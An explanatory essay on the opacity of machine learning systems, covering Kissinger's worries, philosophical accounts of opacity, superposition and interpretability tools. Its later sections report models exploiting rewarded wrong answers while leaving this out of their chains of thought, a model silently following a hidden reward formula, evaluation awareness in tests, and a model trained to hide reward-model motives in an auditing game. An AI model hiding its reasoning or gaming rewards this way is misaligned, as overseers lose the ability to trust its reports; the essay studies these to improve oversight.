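# The opacity of machine learning systems and its consequences for human control and competence

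## What is the worry, and where does it come from?

In the June 2018 Atlantic essay *How the Enlightenment Ends*, Henry Kissinger, a historian and former US secretary of state, asked how people will manage artificial intelligence (AI), improve it, "or at the very least prevent it from doing harm". The most ominous concern, he wrote, was that AI, by mastering certain skills faster and more definitively than people do, might in the long run erode people's competence and "the human condition itself as it turns it into data".

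Engineers train modern AI systems on data instead of programming them step by step, and even the engineers can explain only part of how a system reaches its outputs. A system is opaque to someone who relies on it but does not know the facts that explain its outputs. Kissinger linked this opacity to two further worries, that people may lose control of such systems and that they may lose abilities of their own.

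Kissinger came to the subject by accident. He was about to skip a session on AI at a conference on transatlantic affairs. Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, stood in the doorway and urged him to go back in, Kissinger recalled in 2021 at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology*. The speaker described a program that would soon challenge champions at the board game Go. Fortune (2023) traces Kissinger's interest to the 2016 Bilderberg conference, but in 2018 he dated the session to "three years ago", which points to 2015. The earlier date fits better because the program had already beaten one of the world's best players by March 2016.

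### Three areas of concern

One of Kissinger's three special concerns is that AI may produce results nobody intended, because it lacks the context that people bring to an instruction. His example was Tay, a chatbot meant to make friendly conversation in the style of a 19-year-old girl, which began to produce racist and sexist replies. He also asked whether small deviations of this kind could build up into catastrophic ones.

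Another worry is that AI may achieve the goals people set for it and, in doing so, change how people think and what they value. He wrote that Go players used to play both to win and to learn strategies they might apply elsewhere in life, whereas the machine plays only to win. He also wondered whether children should learn values from conversations with algorithms.

Kissinger's last worry is that AI may reach its goals but be unable to explain its conclusions. He imagined a driverless car that must hit either a grandparent or a child. If asked for its reasons, the car could truthfully answer only that it had been trained to act and not to explain. He then turned to liability for AI's mistakes, and to what happens to societies that can no longer interpret their world in terms that are meaningful to them.

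Only this last concern is about opacity. A system that everyone understood could still misread an instruction, and people could still pick up habits of thought from it. The fear for human competence is not on the list. Kissinger raised it just before the list, as the culmination of his other questions, and argued for it mostly by asking more questions. Finding out whether he was right requires examining each part of the worry separately.

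### Four claims

The worry contains at least four claims:

1. AI models are opaque, even to the people who build them.
2. Opacity weakens oversight, meaning the checking, correcting and stopping of AI systems by people.
3. When machines master a skill faster than people do, people lose the skill or never acquire it.
4. AI reduces human activity to data, and something of value goes missing on the way.

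Any of these could be true while the others are false. An opaque model may be safe to use if tests catch its failures. A pocket calculator is not opaque in any troubling sense, yet people who rely on one may get worse at arithmetic. An employer can record everything its staff do without anyone's skill declining. Researchers also study each differently: opacity by trying to work out what happens inside models, oversight by checking whether supervisors catch errors, and skill by testing people, preferably after taking the machine away.

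Early reactions to Kissinger's essay addressed different claims. For Axios' *Will AI make us dumb?* (2018), a reporter asked half a dozen people about it. Daniel Weld, who studies human-computer interaction at the University of Washington, worried that human abilities may atrophy. Andrew Ng, the founder of the research group Google Brain, called AI a tool like a calculator. The Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber spoke about control and advised against blindly relying on autonomous systems. Axios took Kissinger to mean a future AI with human-like thought in many fields, but his argument requires less. He wrote of "certain competencies", and his main examples were programs that played board games.

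### How training produces rules that nobody wrote

A model is a mathematical function that turns numbers representing an input, such as a board position or a sentence, into numbers representing an output, such as a move or the next word. The output also depends on the model's weights, the numbers inside it that training adjusts.

Suppose a model has a single weight and multiplies its input by that weight. If the weight is 2 and the input is 3, the model outputs 6. The correct answer in the training data is 9, so the error is 3 and the squared error is 9. The training algorithm uses calculus to determine that a larger weight would reduce the error, and raises the weight slightly, say to 2.18. The output becomes 6.54 and the squared error falls to about 6.05. The algorithm then makes more small adjustments using other examples. This procedure is called gradient descent. Large models have billions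 of weights, and the algorithm can adjust all of them at every step.

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) describes machine learning as a way to get computers to carry out tasks "without explicit instructions", often by picking up patterns in data and extending them to new cases. Chess programs show what explicit instructions look like. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, then a world-champion program, worked. Its programmers listed things that matter in a position, including the value of the pieces, pawn structure and the safety of the king. They gave each item a weight, and the program added up the weighted items to score the position. They set some of the weights by automatic tuning, but every weight still belonged to something a chess player can name, so automatic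 adjustment does not by itself make a program opaque.

In a neural network, the type of model behind most current AI, nobody supplies such a list. The network receives the raw input, the algorithm adjusts all the weights together to reduce the error, and no weight comes with a label. People choose the network's layout, the training data and the measure of error, but they do not write the rule by which the finished model prefers one output to another. For some tasks, they could not have written one. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist found successful rules of thumb for Go, and programs had to learn the game from records of play or by playing themselves.

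### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

The Go program that Kissinger had heard about was AlphaGo, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. It combines a policy network, which proposes moves, with a value network, which predicts the winner from a given position. As Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) report in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, the policy network first learned to predict expert players' moves from 30 million positions on an online Go server. It correctly predicted 57% of expert moves in positions held back for testing. A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself. It received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the algorithm adjusted its weights to make moves that had led to wins more likely. After this training, the copy beat the original, which had only imitated people, in more than 80% of their games.

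AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in March 2016. In the second game against Lee, it played the now-famous Move 37. Google DeepMind puts the prior chance of that move at 1 in 10,000 (*AlphaGo*).

Kissinger described a machine that learned Go from the rules and from games against itself. That leaves out AlphaGo's human examples, but it fits DeepMind's later program AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with no human games at all. Self-play in AlphaZero works as follows:

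1. The weights start at random values, so the network's first estimates are worthless.
2. Before each move the program runs 800 simulations of how play might continue. These favour moves that the network rates highly and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. The program then chooses a move in proportion to how often the simulations took it.
3. The program plays both sides to the end of the game, and the rules determine the score: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss.
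4. The algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the network's predicted result closer to the real one, and its move probabilities closer to those from the simulations.
5. New games begin with the new weights.

The quantity that the algorithm reduces in step 4 is

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, v is the result the network predicted, p is the network's move probabilities, and π is the move probabilities from the simulations. The last term discourages very large weights, with θ standing for all the weights and c for a constant. The method works because the simulations look ahead and so tend to find better moves than the network's first guess. After training, the network can predict without a search moves that it previously needed one to find, so the next search starts from a better guess.

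AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. In a match of 100 games it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Kissinger was struck that it took only a few hours to reach a level of skill that had taken people 1,500 years. He was right about the hours, but they included a great deal of practice. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialized chips to generate the training games, and the full nine-hour run in chess took 44 million games. The amount of searching AlphaZero did during play matters more for opacity. It searched about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The network's estimates steered the search toward promising lines, so a much larger share of the program's strength lay in weights that nobody had written.

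### Two statements that need correcting

Most deployed models don't learn from use. The developer trains the model and releases it with fixed weights, which the model applies to each new input. AlphaZero was also fixed when it played Stockfish, because DeepMind had finished training it before the match. Kissinger first wrote that AI systems are "in constant flux" as they acquire new data and use it to try to improve themselves. But in *The Age of AI* (2021), he, Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist and dean at MIT, wrote that most AIs cannot train and execute at the same time. Schmidt nevertheless told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that year that the technology "changes all the time".

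A model with fixed weights can still answer the same question in different ways, since many programs choose at random among likely outputs, and the input may include new material such as search results. Developers also replace models with new versions. Between versions, though, the weights stay the same, so researchers can examine and test the same model as often as they like. This makes control somewhat easier than the essay suggests, although it does not make the model's workings understandable.

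The other statement, that AI "establishes its own objectives" unlike earlier automation, is wrong about AlphaZero. Its designers set the objective by building scores of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss into its training, and the program worked out how to get the +1. Kissinger's later remark in the same essay that AI "knows only one purpose" in Go is closer to the truth. A year later, in *The Metamorphosis*, published in The Atlantic, he, Schmidt and Huttenlocher wrote that AI has no "independently developed intent or goals". A narrower worry remains even when people set the objective. Kissinger and colleagues write in their book that a system may well find unintended means of achieving it.

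### Later versions of the argument

*The Age of AI* moved the emphasis from control to knowledge. *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI*, a Wall Street Journal essay by the same authors, summarized the book's thesis that AI challenges the primacy of human reason because it detects aspects of the world faster than people do, and sometimes in ways people do not understand. They cited AlphaZero and halicin, an antibiotic that MIT researchers found in 2020 with a model that searched a huge number of compounds. Kissinger told the Council on Foreign Relations that the researchers "know that it works" but do not know why.

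The three authors put the point most sharply in *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, published in The Wall Street Journal in February 2023, three months after the release of the chatbot ChatGPT. They wrote that highly complex AI "furthers human knowledge but not human understanding". Enlightenment science advanced in steps that others could test and teach. A language model gives a result without the steps, and nobody can say which sources or reasons it is based on.

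The halicin case shows that this claim mixes two kinds of ignorance. Chemists may not know why the model picked halicin, and they may not know why halicin kills bacteria. Laboratory work can answer the second question without anyone examining the model. In such cases, understanding can come after the discovery, so the charge against AI is weaker than the one in the essay. The charge is stronger where there is nothing to study except the model's answer.

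The 2023 essay also restated the fear that people will lose skills, saying that their critical thinking, writing and design abilities may atrophy to the extent that they use their brains less and their machines more. That argument does not depend on opacity. The essay conceded that even "fully interpretable and accurate" models would pose problems rooted in human conduct, such as students cheating on exams.

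Kissinger finished his last book, *Genesis*, in the week before his death in November 2023. He wrote it with Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former head of research at Microsoft, and it appeared in late 2024. Publishers Weekly's review quotes its warning that conclusions nobody can explain might bring back a "premodern acceptance of unexplained authority". The book is more hopeful about human ability than the 2018 essay. In passages that the lawyer Ralph Losey quotes in *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*, *Genesis* warns that a great many people could become "primarily passive consumers of AI-generated content", but considers it likely that people, given time, would choose to keep working as thinkers and doers, "avoiding atrophy", for pleasure and pride if no longer for pay. It attributes this choice to human instinct and offers no measurements to support the prediction.

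## What makes a trained AI model opaque?

A bank's scoring rule can be opaque to an applicant the bank rejects and clear to the analyst who wrote it. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gave the definition that much of the later literature starts from. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which are roughly the steps that bear on whether the result deserves belief. Humphreys, a philosopher of science, did not specify exactly what these elements include, because that depends on the kind of process. In a mathematical proof, for example, one reader may need a step that another finds too trivial to count.

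Humphreys also defined a stronger condition, essential opacity, in which a person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant elements of a process. He was writing about computer simulations, whose calculations are mostly so fast and complex that no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand them. Learning more can end ordinary opacity but not essential opacity, though a change of method may remove it. Humphreys wrote that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found an exact solution to equations that a simulation now works through step by step.

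The word "all" makes this a demanding definition. A process is still opaque to a person who knows every relevant element except one, so most complicated machines are opaque to most people. Whether this is worrying depends on which elements they don't know and why.

### Secrecy, illiteracy and mismatch

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell sorted opacity in machine learning by its causes. She distinguished three, and each invites its own remedy:

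- Secrecy: a company or a government hides how its system works. The remedy is disclosure, or an audit by a trusted outsider where full disclosure would do harm.
- Technical illiteracy: the code is available, but most people cannot read it. The remedy is education, or help from someone who can.
- A mismatch between high-dimensional optimization and human reasoning: training adjusts a great many weights at once, and nothing in it favors a result that people can follow in their own terms. The remedy is a simpler model, or research that tries to explain the complicated one.

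The mismatch is a problem of complexity, which affects all users equally, as Doboszewski and Elder (2026) point out in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*. Secrecy and illiteracy, the other two causes, prevent only some people from understanding the system. The philosophy essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* criticizes Burrell for never defining opacity itself, and identifies her mismatch as a variant of Humphreys's notion. The two accounts are therefore compatible, since Humphreys defines opacity and Burrell explains its causes.

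### Opaque data

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, classifies opacity mainly by who lacks the knowledge. Suppose a bank tells a customer that "the system" has refused a credit card application. Müller calls the opacity shallow if the bank could find out the reason but doesn't pass it on. He calls it standard, or black box, opacity if even the bank's experts cannot explain the output. A black box is a system that people know only by its inputs and outputs. The customer gets the same letter in both cases, so cannot tell which kind of opacity applies.

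Müller's deep opacity concerns what a set of data might reveal, and it would exist even if experts understood every model perfectly. Nobody can say in advance what future methods will extract from a dataset, or what will emerge when someone combines it with another one. His example comes from neonatal intensive care, where hospitals used monitoring data from premature babies mainly to trigger alarms and threw almost all of it away. When researchers analyzed the full stream, they found signs of potentially fatal conditions before any symptoms appeared. Before that analysis, a hospital could not have kept a promise to list everything those records contained.

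A plain spreadsheet of patients can be deeply opaque in Müller's sense, although the word "deep" misleadingly suggests a network that is especially hard to read. AlphaZero is a black box, but its training games contain no personal information.

In Burrell's general description of opacity, the recipient of a decision rarely has any concrete sense of how or why it came about. Müller also treats this as a special case that fits shallow opacity, which understates Burrell's account because the mismatch keeps experts from understanding the decision too. He is unclear about whether research could remove standard opacity. In one passage he says it limits what experts can know "even after research", but in another he contrasts deep opacity with cases that an expert can overcome.

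### Opaque training

A person may also fail to understand how training produced a model. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish prediction opacity, not knowing which patterns a finished model uses, from learning opacity, not understanding how the weights change during training. Søgaard similarly distinguishes inference-opacity from training-opacity in *On the opacity of deep neural networks*. Either kind can occur without the other. For example, a training run that is hard to predict may still produce a model with three weights that anyone can read.

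Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to three properties of training:

- It is sensitive to the starting weights. In one experiment they cite, a network failed to train at all with one recipe for random starting weights and trained successfully with another, although the recipes differed in a single parameter.
- It involves feedback. The algorithm calculates the change to each weight from the current values of all the weights, so every change affects the next round of changes everywhere else.
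- It is sensitive to the data and their order. In another experiment, researchers altered one training image too slightly for anyone to see the difference, and the resulting model changed its predictions on 16 of 30 test images.

Researchers can have the code, the data and the complete record of the weights at every step, and still be unable to predict what a change will do. A standard example from the study of complex systems shows how this is possible. The rule is to multiply a number between 0 and 1 by one minus itself, multiply the result by four, and repeat. Starting from 0.51, ten rounds give about 0.53. Starting from 0.52, they give about 0.996. Each step is simple arithmetic, but knowing the rule gives little idea of what ten rounds will produce.

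Stein and Raidl conclude from this that learning opacity "is not a matter of lack of access or cognitive limitation". They make a good case about access, but their claim about cognitive limits conflicts with Humphreys's view that opacity always depends on who is trying to know. It also fits poorly with their own standard of understanding, which is a researcher's ability to foresee the broad consequences of a choice without exact calculation. Another researcher might have more of that ability, or a better theory might supply it. The complexity belongs to the training process, but whether it prevents someone from understanding still depends on that person. Stein and Raidl also suggest that some sources of opacity "may be irreducible". This is plausible if the goal is to predict a training run in advance, but it does not follow that nobody could explain the finished model.

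### Why publishing the weights is not enough

If a developer publishes a model's code and weights, anyone with suitable hardware can calculate any of its outputs and inspect every number in the calculation. Søgaard even remarks that in a sense deep neural networks "are not opaque at all".

Yet a person can have access to every number in a model without understanding it. Doboszewski and Elder describe the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, how the code carries it out, and how the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. Publication helps a great deal with the code and the run, but it cannot explain how the trained model works as a whole if nobody knows. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

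A small spam filter shows what an opaque model lacks. Suppose the filter adds 2 points for the word "free", adds 3 for "winner", subtracts 4 for "meeting", and marks a message as spam if the total is above 3. A message with "free" and "winner" scores 5 and goes to the spam folder. Without "winner", it would have scored 2 and reached the inbox. The weights explain the decision and show what would have changed it.

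A larger model might have two hidden units between the words and the score. Each hidden unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative.

- Unit A adds 2 for "free", adds 1 for "winner" and subtracts 3 for "meeting".
- Unit B subtracts 1 for "free", adds 2 for "winner" and adds 2 for "meeting".
- The final score is three times A minus twice B.

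A message containing only "free" gives A = 2 and B = 0, for a score of 6. Adding "winner" gives A = 3 and B = 1, which raises the score to 7. But an empty message scores 0, and adding "winner" to it gives A = 1 and B = 2, which lowers the score to −1. The same word counts toward spam in one message and against it in another, so "winner" no longer has a single weight that a reader could look up. The filter is still easy to understand, because three words allow only eight combinations and a reader can check them all. With 20 words there are more than a million combinations. With 10,000 words and 100 hidden units, there are a million weights between the words and the units, and each unit may combine all 10,000 words.

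Publishing all million weights would not tell a reader why a particular message went to the spam folder. The reader could repeat the arithmetic and confirm the score, but would still not have the kind of reason the three-word filter provided.

Humphreys called this representational opacity in his later work. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) explains that Humphreys regarded a network's representations as distributed and also as implicit, meaning that a reader needs further inference to work out what they refer to. In Ratti's example, a psychiatrist helps choose the measurements that a model takes from brain scans, such as cortical thickness, and other psychiatrists can judge the choice by the standards of their field. But if the network constructs its own measurements from the pixels, they may be unable to tell what it is measuring.

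### Three features in two dimensions

A network's activations are the numbers it calculates while processing a particular input. A neuron is a unit whose activation a researcher can read off. Some neurons stand for a single feature, a property of the input or of the model's reasoning that the activations represent, which makes them easier to interpret. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reported in *Toy Models of Superposition* that such neurons seem rare in large language models, where many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

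One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. For example, the activations of two neurons locate a point on a plane, and each feature corresponds to a direction on that plane. Only two directions can be at right angles to each other, so a third must overlap with at least one of them.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper et al., 2026) illustrates this with colors. Red has the direction (1, 0), green has (−1/2, √3/2) and blue has (−1/2, −√3/2). Each direction is an arrow of length 1, 120 degrees from the other two. When several features are active, the network adds their arrows. To read a feature back, one multiplies each of the two activations by the matching coordinate of that feature's direction and adds the results.

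Suppose red and green are both active at full strength. Their arrows add up to (0.5, 0.87). The reading for red is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.87 = 0.5. The reading for green is −0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87, which is also 0.5. The reading for blue, which is absent, is −0.5 × 0.5 − 0.87 × 0.87 = −1. The table gives the other cases.

| Active features | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Red reading | Green reading | Blue reading |
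|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Red and green | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unwanted contributions are called interference. A network can filter some of it out by setting negative readings to zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) shows that this recovers a single active feature exactly, at any strength. When two features are active, the filter identifies the right pair but at half strength. When all three are equally active, the arrows cancel, and no method can distinguish that input from one with no active features.

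Someone who looks at one neuron at a time will be misled. Neuron 1 has the same value, −0.5, for green and for blue. Neuron 2 has the value 0.87 for green, whether or not red is also present. A researcher might label neuron 1 a red detector because red alone gives it its highest value, and then take a value of 0.5 to mean a weak red when red and green were both fully present.

The original values can still be recovered as long as no more than two features are active at once. A reader can subtract the lowest of the three readings from each of them and divide the results by 1.5. For red and green, the readings 0.5, 0.5 and −1 become 1, 1 and 0, which are the correct values. Without that limit the method fails. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that a dark red, with one third of full red and nothing else, has the same two activations as a salmon pink made from all three colors. So a reader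 needs to know the feature directions and how many features can be active together. Both are given in this example, but in a trained network researchers have to estimate the directions, and they dispute how well their tools do it.

Training can favor this arrangement because most features are absent from most inputs. Shi and colleagues analyze the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension. Each feature is present with probability p, and one pushes the activation up while the other pushes it down. The features are misread only when both are present. If they are independent, this happens with probability p², and the expected squared error over the two features is 2p². If the network instead stored one feature perfectly and always treated the other as absent, the error would be p. For features that appear in 1% of inputs, sharing therefore reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002,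 a factor of 50.

Elhage and colleagues observed the same tendency in small trained networks. They gave a model five features of differing importance and only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were usually present, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposing pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

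Interference need not be as severe as in the triangle. For n directions of length 1 in d dimensions, the largest overlap between any two must be at least √((n − d) / (d(n − 1))). This minimum is 0.5 for three directions in two dimensions, but only about 0.03 for 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions. A wide network can therefore hold many more features than it has neurons with modest interference, provided that few are active together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that rare features are natural candidates for overlapping directions, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions with less overlap.

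Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from models this small. A polysemantic neuron also does not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues explain that if two features are at right angles to each other but 45 degrees from the neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't interfere. Rotating the axes to line up with the features separates them. Someone who examined only single neurons could not tell this harmless case from the triangle.

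### Three hard cases

A tax office may run a program with millions of lines that no employee knows in full. On a strict reading of Humphreys, the program is opaque to every employee. But somebody wrote each line for a reason, so if a taxpayer disputes a bill, an engineer can explain the amount by tracing it to the rule that produced it.

The number of steps doesn't determine whether a process is opaque either. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000,000 performs far more additions than anyone could follow, but anyone who knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 can say what the answer must be and why. Under Humphreys's definition, whether the process is opaque depends on what counts as relevant. It is essentially opaque if every addition is a relevant element but transparent if only the rule is, and the rule is the sensible choice here. A neural network is different because nobody has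 a comparably short rule for what its weights do together.

A secret but simple credit score is the reverse case. Suppose a lender awards 40 points for each year at the same address, deducts 100 for a missed payment, and refuses anyone with fewer than 150. An applicant with four years and one missed payment scores 60 and never learns why the lender refused. The score is opaque to the applicant but not essentially opaque, and in Müller's terms its opacity is shallow. A one-page disclosure would remove the opacity for anyone who can do the arithmetic. Doboszewski and Elder mention a real system of this type, COMPAS, which US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is a black box to outsiders because it is proprietary, but its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to understand.

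Disclosure would not settle every complaint. Müller argues that people who ask why a system refused them want a justification as well as a cause. The published formula would show the applicant that the missed payment made the difference, but not that a missed payment ought to lower the score by 100 points, or that years at an address should count at all.

An open-weight language model, whose weights anyone can download, is the hardest of the three for these schemes. Its weights are not secret, though developers often keep the training data to themselves. Education helps less than it does with an ordinary program because, as Beisbart (2026) writes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, even computer scientists struggle to understand why AI applications produce certain outputs. Reading the weights of a 70-billion-weight model at one per second would take more than 2,200 years and yield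 only a list of numbers. The opacity that remains is Burrell's mismatch, or Müller's standard opacity.

It is less certain that such a model is essentially opaque. The model is essentially opaque if every multiplication counts as relevant, but by that standard so is the program that adds up a billion numbers. If the relevant elements are the features and the way the model combines them, people do not know most of them today, but that does not prove they never could. Humphreys defined ordinary opacity relative to a time, so a model can be opaque to everyone in 2026 and less opaque later, even if its weights stay the same.

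In Humphreys's definition, the model itself can also take the place of the person. *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) notes that a chatbot such as Claude Opus 4.8 appears to have no insight into its own workings either, so asking it how it reached an answer does not solve the problem. The essay also predicts that opacity will spread beyond the models. When an organization puts a language model into an administrative process, the model replaces steps that staff could previously inspect, and the organization may then redesign the rest of the process around it.

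## How much of a model's working can researchers read?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, is the easiest part of a model's working to read, but it explains the answer only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes the process that produced the answer.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether models' chains of thought reveal what influenced their answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. If the hint made a model switch to the hinted answer, a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, in 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks where a particular wrong answer earned full marks. The models learned to exploit this more than 99% of the time,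 but on most of the tasks they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of their chains of thought.

Newer models leave things out too. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included in its instructions a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. Small changes to the prompt alter this effect, and it does not seem to occur in the public version of the model. In another case, the model repeatedly gave its answer as 48, although its written calculations kept arriving at the correct answer, 24.

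Chains of thought are more informative when a task is hard. A model can perform only a limited number of steps for each word it writes, so it has to write down intermediate results when a task takes more steps than that. For this reason, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, considers chains of thought very useful for monitoring. But he expects larger models to do more of their reasoning before they write anything, and does not think the method will work forever. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how models behave, have therefore built tools that read a model's activations directly.

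### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of stages called layers. At each layer, each token has a list of numbers called activations. If the model stores its features in superposition, so that they overlap, each number means little on its own. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features.

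The autoencoder takes in the activations for one token at one layer. It multiplies them by its own weights and sets negative results to zero, which gives a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero. It then tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up the directions of the active features. Training reduces

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here x is the original activations, x̂ is the rebuilt ones, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and λ is a constant that sets how strongly training favors having few active features. After training, researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

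In the earlier example with three colors, setting negative readings to zero recovered red and green at only half strength. An autoencoder that worked this way would identify the right features but rebuild the activations badly, turning (0.5, 0.87) into (0.25, 0.43).

Real autoencoders lose information as well. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a model's activations at a single layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them usually makes the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Nanda replied that this seemed true but that the drop in quality is difficult to convert into computing power. The estimate applies only to the autoencoders of 2024. Barez and colleagues list other problems in their survey of the field, including features that never activate, duplicate features,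 and features that change when training starts from different random values.

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model's features affect one another as it responds to a prompt. Researchers use calculus to estimate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to investigate why Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its tools. They gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. In the graph, an "ends in 91" feature was already active while the model processed the question, and it outweighed the "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. The model had worked out its own answer before it received the tool's result, and it mostly relied on that answer.

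When Anthropic introduced its attribution graphs in March 2025, it wrote that even on short, simple prompts the graphs captured only a fraction of the model's computation. Researchers needed a few hours to understand the graphs for a prompt of only tens of words. A graph also cannot show the effect of anything its features leave out.

### Natural language autoencoders

A newer tool returns sentences instead of a list of features. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a round trip from activations to text and back, using three copies of the same model:

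1. The first copy, which stays fixed, processes a text. Researchers record its activations for one token at one layer.
2. The second copy, the verbalizer, takes in these activations and writes a short explanation in English.
3. The third copy, the reconstructor, takes in only the explanation and tries to recover the activations.
4. The training algorithm compares the recovered activations with the original ones. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the difference, and adjusts the verbalizer to write explanations from which the reconstructor does better.

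At first, a verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received activations as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a model might be processing at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor on these guesses before starting the round trips. They measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

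FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Training on the guesses typically brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and the round trips raised it to 0.6–0.8.

The tool helped Anthropic find out why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Korean or another language. In one such conversation, the explanations mentioned Russian before the user mentioned vodka, and long before the model wrote any Russian. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language, which would teach a model to guess the user's "real" language from faint clues. They searched the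 training data and found such examples.

Researchers can also edit an explanation to test whether the model uses what the explanation describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The explanations mentioned a rabbit before the model began the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The edit worked about half the time, and the model then usually ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house".

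### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's representation, stated or unstated, that someone is testing it. Anthropic found signs of it in the explanations for 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. In a test of whether the model takes destructive actions, such as deleting important files, the figure was 16%, although the model's output never mentioned any suspicion of being tested. In real conversations, it was under 1%.

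To get these figures, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from each response and generated an explanation for each. A response counted if a grading model judged that at least one of its 50 explanations showed awareness of a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

This rule makes the percentages hard to interpret. If the grading model wrongly flagged 0.6% of explanations at random, it would count 26% of responses as aware, because 1 − 0.994⁵⁰ is about 0.26. But such errors would affect real conversations just as much, so they cannot explain the difference between 26% and under 1%.

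Other checks support the measurement. Measured awareness rose when the researchers strengthened the activation patterns associated with testing and fell when they weakened them. It also fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations when they rewrote the test prompts to be more realistic, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance. The method can also miss awareness. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone, it detected less awareness than the model openly stated, apparently because few of the 50 tokens came from the short passage where the model said so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the rates to compare tests rather than to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test.

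### An auditing game

Anthropic also tested whether the tool could help uncover a hidden motive. It trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to work out that the model's strange habits came from what it had learned about reward models.

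Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12–15% of attempts when it had a natural language autoencoder. It succeeded in less than 3% of attempts without the autoencoder, even when it had other interpretability tools.

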